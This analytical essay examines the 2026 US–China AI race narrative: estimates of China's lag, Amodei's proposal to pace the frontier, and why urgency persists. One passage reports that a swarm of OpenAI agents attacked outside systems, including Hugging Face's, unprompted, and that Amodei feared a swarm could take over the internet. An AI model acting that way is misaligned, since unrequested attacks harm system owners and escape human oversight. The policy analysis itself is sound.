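The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* was as pessimistic about China as Axios had been about America in July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put China's possible lag at up to nine months. Two days later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on The Information's article, described the American lead as growing from 3–6 months to nine months. The nine-month figure seems to have come from reporting on the US access restrictions rather than new tests,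 and it is unclear who first calculated it.

A rough calculation shows that nine months is at least plausible. A country's lag grows by a month each month until it releases a better model, so its average lag is the lag on release day plus half the time between releases. If that time doubles from six months to twelve, the average lag rises by three months, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release as before. An average lag of three to six months would become six to nine. This overstates the effect if other Chinese companies release good models in between, as they usually have.

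| When | Source | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| July | UK AISI | Open-weight models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models, test scores | 3% |
| October | Zhang | Chinese models | 2 to 3 months |
| October | Clark | Chinese models | 6 to 12 months |
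| November | Ahmed | Forecast after the new curbs | up to 9 months |

The November figure is a forecast, while most of the others are based on models that already exist. Chinese models did not get worse that month, and Z.ai released a new one, GLM-5.4, which it said could match models three or four times as large. A researcher who became calmer in November would have been responding to a forecast about chips and access.

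### How the reactions differed from January 2025

Much of the commentary on K3 was about money, as it had been after R1, when Nvidia's shares collapsed. Axios wrote that the model threatened American companies' prices, their valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Four days after the announcement, Thompson (2026) wrote in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that everyone was worried but that the leading American companies would be fine. Thompson was mainly concerned that the United States lacked good open models of its own.

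The US government's response was harsher than in 2025. After R1, Trump called DeepSeek's work positive and denied that it was a security threat. In July 2026 the president's science adviser accused Moonshot of copying, and Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments. The public accusations followed in September and the chip rule in November.

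This sequence is hard to attribute to K3. Lutnick had announced within a week that America was still ahead, and officials then imposed new restrictions while describing China as behind. They may have taken K3 more seriously than they admitted, or they may have wanted the restrictions anyway. CAISI's lower estimate of the lag, published before K3 appeared, had given them another reason for concern.

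The AI companies' reactions changed the most. In January 2025, Meta set up war rooms and Sam Altman promised to bring releases forward. Two months after K3, the head of a leading company asked the whole industry to slow down.

### Fear of their own systems

Clark's first reaction to K3, in the July newsletter, was to worry that releasing its weights would spread powerful AI that nobody could control. Most ideas for making AI safe assume that a few companies run the best models and can block dangerous uses. Clark's objection already had little to do with competition between countries, since it would apply equally to an open model of the same strength from California.

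On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Amodei gave two reasons, neither related to China. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

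The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

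Amodei's essay treated China as a limit on how far the slowdown could go. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He had asked for tighter controls in January 2025, when DeepSeek had just surprised many people, and again in January 2026, when China seemed further behind. This demand has hardly changed with the estimates, but his view of how fast American companies should go has changed.

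Fear of China is a poor explanation for that change. The published gap was then close to its narrowest, so someone motivated mainly by the threat should have wanted to speed up. Some critics made that argument. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that the plan would help America's rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had not shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, only asserted it. Bauschard also asked why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest.

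Amodei could answer that the two fears are compatible. If chip controls keep China from catching up, American companies can slow down to make their models safe without losing their lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had taken a similar line, describing the American position as one of great strength and the main task as not squandering it. The weak point of this argument is that it depends on how much Chinese progress comes from distillation. If Chinese companies mostly copy American models, an American slowdown slows them too, but if their progress is mostly home-grown, the lead shrinks with every month of the slowdown.

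A less flattering explanation is commercial interest. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race among AI companies and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose from an agreement that holds everyone to the same pace. Altman's support is harder to explain this way, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to Anthropic.

By October, according to 凤凰网, Clark was saying that Chinese models were still too stupid to produce runaway swarms of agents, but that Chinese companies would face the same risks within months. Clark called for common safety standards, outside audits and international talks. In this account, a smaller lag is still bad news because a second country could lose control of its systems sooner.

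There is less evidence about ordinary staff, and most of it is anonymous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, summarises the options they were discussing: keep future models inside the companies, sell narrower products, or stop training more powerful models.

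Wanting to stop training is the opposite of the urgency a race is supposed to produce. But two dozen sources are not a representative sample of thousands of employees, and people who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be the most worried. Their conversations were about whether to release models, so they might have said more about China if someone had asked. The article also came out the same week as the reports that China was falling behind, when stopping would have seemed less risky. Amodei's proposal is stronger evidence in this respect because it came before that news.

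Karpf reported that Altman responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which also contrasts with the 2017 warning about a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Someone who mainly feared that China would build AGI first would have little reason to welcome a slowdown, unless it also bound Chinese companies or those companies could not catch up. However, welcoming the plan commits Altman to little until other companies agree to it.

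Hardly any of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024 named geopolitics as their main worry, so most had no great fear of China that could give way to fear of AI. The clearest change was among company leaders, who had long used the rivalry with China to argue for faster development and now discussed it mainly as an obstacle to slowing down.

### Security practitioners and the public

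National security practitioners had similar doubts about speed even before K3. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), and closed the survey on July 15, the day before Moonshot's announcement. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The respondents preferred caution to speed and would not have prioritized highly autonomous, general-purpose systems.

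The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, supported the survey, so people who share its concerns may have been more willing to take part. The respondents answered when the most recent official estimate had China about six months behind. Repeating the questions after K3 would have shown whether a narrower gap made respondents less cautious.

In June, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of American adults thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while a third were unsure. Every estimate discussed here, by contrast, put the best American models ahead. K3 can't have caused the mistaken belief that China led, because Pew finished its interviews on June 28.

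Democrats were more likely than Republicans, and women more likely than men, to think China was ahead, but both groups were less likely to attach great importance to American leadership. Among Democrats, 43% thought China was more advanced and 34% considered American leadership very or extremely important, compared with 30% and 54% among Republicans. These groups differ in many other ways, and they are not AI researchers. Still, if fear of falling behind made people care about the race, one would expect the opposite pattern.

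## Why urgency may stay high when the estimates change

Between early 2025 and late 2026, estimates of China's lag ranged from about two months to a year, yet most politicians and executives who spoke of a race kept treating it as urgent. Few researchers named the rivalry as their main worry, so the urgency to be explained is mainly that of leaders and the minority of researchers who share their fear. It could be a reasonable response to uncertainty, a belief they kept after the evidence stopped supporting it, a product of self-interest, or a reaction to something that has little to do with China.

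### When a longer lead changes nothing

A lead of a few months may be too uncertain to rely on. Let L be the number of months by which we expect the United States to reach a decisive technology before China. Let σ (sigma) be the uncertainty about L, measured as a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true lead will be within σ months of L about two-thirds of the time. China arrives first if the true lead turns out to be negative, and the chance of that is:

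chance that China arrives first = Φ(−L/σ)

Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that lies below a given value. If L is 3 and σ is 6, then −L/σ is −0.5, and 31% of the curve lies below −0.5. Other values give these chances:

| Expected lead | σ = 3 months | σ = 6 months | σ = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 7 months | 1% | 12% | 28% |
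| 12 months | under 0.01% | 2% | 16% |

Someone who thinks that any chance above 5% justifies urgent work, and who puts σ at 6, would behave the same way whether the lead was three months or seven, and would relax only when it reached about ten. Almost every estimate since R1 has been below ten months, so this person's urgency would have stayed constant even if they had read and believed all of them. Joseph Rotblat may have reasoned like this when he left the atomic bomb project only after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb.

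But this defence works only for a yes-or-no decision. The chance still falls from 31% to 12%, and someone deciding how many hours to work or how much risk to accept should respond to a drop that large. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, perceived threat would fall by almost two points.

The defence also depends on σ, which nobody can measure. With σ at 3 months, the same person would work urgently at a lead of three months and relax at seven. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, when the Biden administration was already imposing export controls. With σ at 6 months, a three-year lead leaves China a chance of about one in a billion. A 5% chance would require a σ of about 22 months. A σ that large isn't absurd, because the decisive technology seemed further away in 2022 and distant events are harder to predict. Still, someone who chooses σ after deciding how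 worried to be can justify any degree of urgency.

A 5% threshold also assumes something about the costs of hurrying. Let p be the chance that China arrives first, H the harm if it does, r the share of that danger that urgent work would remove, and C the cost of the work. Urgency is worthwhile if:

p × r × H > C

If H is 100, r is 0.2 and C is 1, the threshold for p is 5%. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing leaves less time and money for making AI safe. If this danger raises C to 3, the threshold rises to 15%, and the same person should hurry if the lead is three months but not if it is seven.

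Finally, L is the lead when the decisive technology arrives, which may differ from today's lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thought a lead of "mere months could be decisive" once AI began to speed up AI research, because the leader's systems would then improve faster than its rivals'. On this view, even a nine-month lead is worth defending. The formula also leaves out whether Chinese companies could advance without American models to copy.

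### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People may also stay alarmed because the explanation they gave themselves for the first alarm still convinces them. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether people give up a belief after learning that all the evidence for it was fictitious.

Their subjects, Stanford students, read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and about each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half. The experimenters then told some of the students that the cases were fictitious and that nobody running the study knew the true relationship between risk-taking and success. Before learning this, some of the 60 students in the second of two experiments also wrote an explanation of the relationship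 the cases suggested.

All the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer to five new questions. Each figure below is the predicted percentage for good firefighters minus the predicted percentage for bad ones.

| Students | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
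| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the students had gone back to their original beliefs, the difference in the last two rows would have been close to zero. Instead, 84% of it remained among those who had written an explanation and 45% among the others. Each group had only ten students, so the percentages are rough. None of the students doubted that the cases were fictitious, but they still thought the relationship they had read about was correct.

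*Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance* reports a later experiment with the same task, in which beliefs again persisted. The students could also think of more arguments for the relationship they had first read about, which may be why they kept believing in it.

Something similar could have happened after R1. A popular explanation for the model was that a chip shortage had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. That explanation does not depend on the $5.6 million training cost, so someone who believed it could learn that the figure was misleading and remain just as worried.

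The comparison is limited because R1 was real. Later estimates added new facts without showing that the old ones were false, so some of the original worry should have remained. Anderson and colleagues also accept that keeping a belief can be reasonable if weak evidence has drawn attention to a real cause. Perseverance would have kept alarmed people alarmed after the better news, but it would also have kept calm people calm after R1, so it doesn't by itself make urgency rise more easily than it falls.

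The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers fit new information about a rival into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous. He also thought they could more easily keep their beliefs if contradictory information came bit by bit, since each piece is small enough to dismiss. The alarm over R1 came within about a week, while the reassuring estimates came over several months, from different organisations and with different caveats. People could therefore have changed their minds about China in January 2025, then explained away each reassuring estimate and continued to feel the same urgency.

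Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. Winston Churchill interpreted each ambiguous Nazi action in light of what he already believed, just as the appeasers did, and he was right. Scientists who gave up a theory at every odd result would make no progress, though their persistence is sometimes a mistake. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, but he put a question mark beside the observation and so missed the chance to discover Neptune.

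Organisations can also hold on to a view because it serves their interests. Jervis thought the CIA tended to see a continuing need for espionage because it would lose its special place in government if that need went away. Yarhi-Milo, another political scientist, later argued that personal biases and organisational interests affect which signs of a rival's intentions people believe.

### Who gains from the race narrative

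Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that China has not been trying to reach superintelligence first. As quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he concludes that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He adds that many of them stand to gain investment, influence or looser regulation from it.

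Chinese policy gives this argument some support. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

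American companies have used the race to ask for many different things. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already funded a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

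Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh aren't independent sources, because Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a paper on the subject with the writer of the Transformer article and its editor. But the advertisements and letters are public, so anyone can check them.

They show only that the race narrative is useful. A company that gains from a warning can still be right, and some of these speakers would probably have given the warning even if they gained nothing from it. The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and both describe their preferred policy as the way to stay ahead. Self-interest can explain why each company reached its conclusion, but not why mentioning China persuades people in Washington. Many of them must already have found the threat believable.

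### Replies from those who fear China

People who take the threat seriously can answer that China's present intentions matter less than what it could do later. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to become a formidable competitor once it decided to mobilise. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. This view does not depend on whether Beijing has used the word "race".

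There are also signs of Chinese ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a Chinese commitment to invest a trillion yuan in AI and robotics. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. And because the trillion yuan is for AI and robotics in general, it is also compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China wants the technology mainly for its economy.

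Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, takes a position between the two. He accepts that the competition and the risks are real, but questions whether the first to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. If he is right, a smaller American lead would still be bad for American companies and soldiers but would not justify emergency measures.

Another reply is that the US lead may exist because of export controls. If so, relaxing when China falls behind would risk losing it. The controls could also explain why China does not seem to be racing, since a shortage of chips could look from outside like a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money.

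The delay to Z.ai's flagship model in late 2026 is consistent with this reply, although American safeguards against distillation became stricter at about the same time. Phenomenal World (2025), however, argues that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The controls may both limit the size of Chinese models and push engineers to do more with each chip.

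Even if the controls did produce the lead, the argument gives American AI researchers no particular reason to finish the next model sooner. It does give officials a reason to keep the controls and stop smuggling. But the US government has not applied the argument consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks defended this by saying that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China building its own.

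### How a false race can become a real one

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of talking about a race from those of actually having one. The two can be connected, because each country may speed up after hearing what the other says. American leaders' claims about China could therefore become true even if they are wrong now.

A false belief can start a race, but only if both sides react strongly to each other. Suppose each country adds k units of effort for every extra unit it sees or imagines in the other, and American officials mistakenly believe that China has added 10 units. If k is 0.5, the United States adds 5, China responds with 2.5, the United States adds another 1.25, and the responses keep shrinking. If k is 1.2, the responses are 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and they keep growing. China's first response, 14.4 units, is already more than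 the Americans had imagined.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a situation in which k would be large. It says Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for ways to pressure the United States, possibly over Taiwan.

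There is some direct evidence of such reactions. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In 2017, Sam Altman warned officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended that the US start such a project.

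So far, though, the Chinese state's response looks weak. Its five-year plan, which came out eight months after the Action Plan, was cautious, and a government that had decided to race might have used stronger language. China may be keeping its real plans secret. Jervis complained that scholars who blamed the Cold War on mutual fear had assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was basically content with the existing order. Someone who explains China's behaviour only as a reaction to America's could make the same mistake, especially since China's goal of leading the world in AI dates from 2017, before most of the American talk.

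A self-fulfilling race would also make b, the effect of perceived threat on urgency, much harder to estimate. People usually assume that a smaller lag makes Americans more urgent. But if American urgency also makes China try harder and so shrinks the lag, greater urgency will coincide with a smaller lag even if American researchers ignore the estimates.

### The race between American companies

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have closer competitors than China. Suppose the nearest American rival is one month behind. With σ at 6 months, that rival has a Φ(−1/6), or about 43%, chance of reaching the decisive technology first, compared with 12% for a Chinese company seven months behind. A researcher who wants their own company to get there first has most reason to worry about the other American companies, and a change of a few months in China's lag would matter little to them.

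Anthropic made a version of this argument to investors. In a pitch quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This is Aschenbrenner's idea of a decisive lead, applied to companies instead of countries.

Domestic rivalry would explain why researchers work hard whatever the estimates of China's lag, and why so few of them mention China in surveys. It could also explain why executives mention China constantly. A company can more plausibly ask Congress for cheaper electricity or fewer rules by warning that America might lose to China than by saying that it is losing to Google. Executives may therefore describe a commercial race in national terms when they speak to the government.

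The two kinds of rivalry are hard to separate completely. A researcher may want America to stay ahead and believe that their own employer is the American company most likely to keep it ahead safely. This person would feel urgency about both Google and DeepSeek, partly out of patriotism.

### Can the race narrative be refuted?

Critics complain that no result could count against the race narrative, since its supporters treat a narrow gap as a reason to hurry and a wide one as a lead to protect. Similarly, Amodei argued for export controls after R1's success, and Chris McGuire argued for them after V4's shortcomings.

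The complaint is justified if it is about how likely China is to win. Suppose someone puts that chance at 20% and thinks the next evaluation is equally likely to show a narrow gap or a wide one. If a narrow gap would raise their estimate to 30%, a wide gap must lower it to 10%, because the two new estimates have to average 20%. Someone who would raise their estimate after either result has made a mistake.

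People can recommend the same action after either result without ignoring the evidence, just as they lock their doors in both safe and dangerous towns. For this reason, McGuire and Amodei could both be right about export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a more extreme position, that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. For someone who believes that, no lead would be long enough, and measuring the gap would be pointless.

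Evidence can also count against individual claims in the narrative. Chinese policy documents are evidence about whether China is trying to reach AGI first. How quickly rivals catch up is evidence about whether a winner would keep its advantage, and findings on distillation are evidence about whether faster American progress would leave China further behind.

The narrative is harder to refute as a whole because people can change which race they mean. In a lecture, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, described the contest as five races and said that America looks well ahead in some, while China is close behind or leading in others. This may well be accurate, but it lets people always find a race that America is losing. OpenAI, for example, went from discussing a narrowing lead in models to discussing an "electron gap".

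Washington's main reason for racing China changed between administrations, but the race continued. Under Biden, officials feared that whichever country built AGI first would dominate permanently. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", and Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. This change supports the critics' charge better than the arguments over export controls do, although Biden's and Trump's advisers were mostly different people and each group may have been consistent.

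Critics of the narrative can protect their own view in a similar way. If Chinese officials don't mention AGI, critics can say China isn't racing, and if China later starts a large AGI programme, they can say American talk provoked it. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what kind of Chinese programme would show that China had AGI ambitions all along.

### Telling the explanations apart

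The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if China fell much further behind, say by two years.

| Explanation | Urgency if China's lag grew to two years | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable threshold | Falls sharply | People can say what lead would be enough |
| Beliefs that outlast evidence | Falls slowly | Urgency drops after people write out the opposite case |
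| Self-interest | Stays high, with new reasons | Views change when a speaker's investments or employer change |
| A self-fulfilling race | Stays high while each side sees the other speeding up | Chinese programmes follow American announcements |
| Rivalry between American companies | Stays high | Urgency drops if American companies agree on a common pace |

No widely accepted estimate since R1 has put China two years behind, so it isn't yet possible to tell from the record whether someone has a reasonable threshold or would never relax. Some other evidence is easier to collect. Anderson and colleagues suggested that people might give up unsupported beliefs more readily if they had to explain why the opposite could be true. A survey could ask half its respondents to write down why China might fall further behind, then compare their urgency with the other half's.

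Changes of job are a limited test of whether people's interests shape their views, because some interests may stay the same. Sacks opposed strict regulation both in the White House and after leaving it, which might suggest that his office did not determine his views. But he was also an investor in AI companies, so his financial interests may not have changed much.

An agreement among American companies to slow down would be more informative, especially if it did not bind China. Researchers who mainly feared other American companies could relax, while those who mainly feared China would have more reason to worry. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 came close to such an agreement, but the companies have not implemented a common limit.

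The easiest step is to decide in advance what evidence would count against one's view, as Jervis advised statesmen to do. Researchers and officials could state now how large a lead, in months on a particular index, would make them work less urgently or accept more safety rules.
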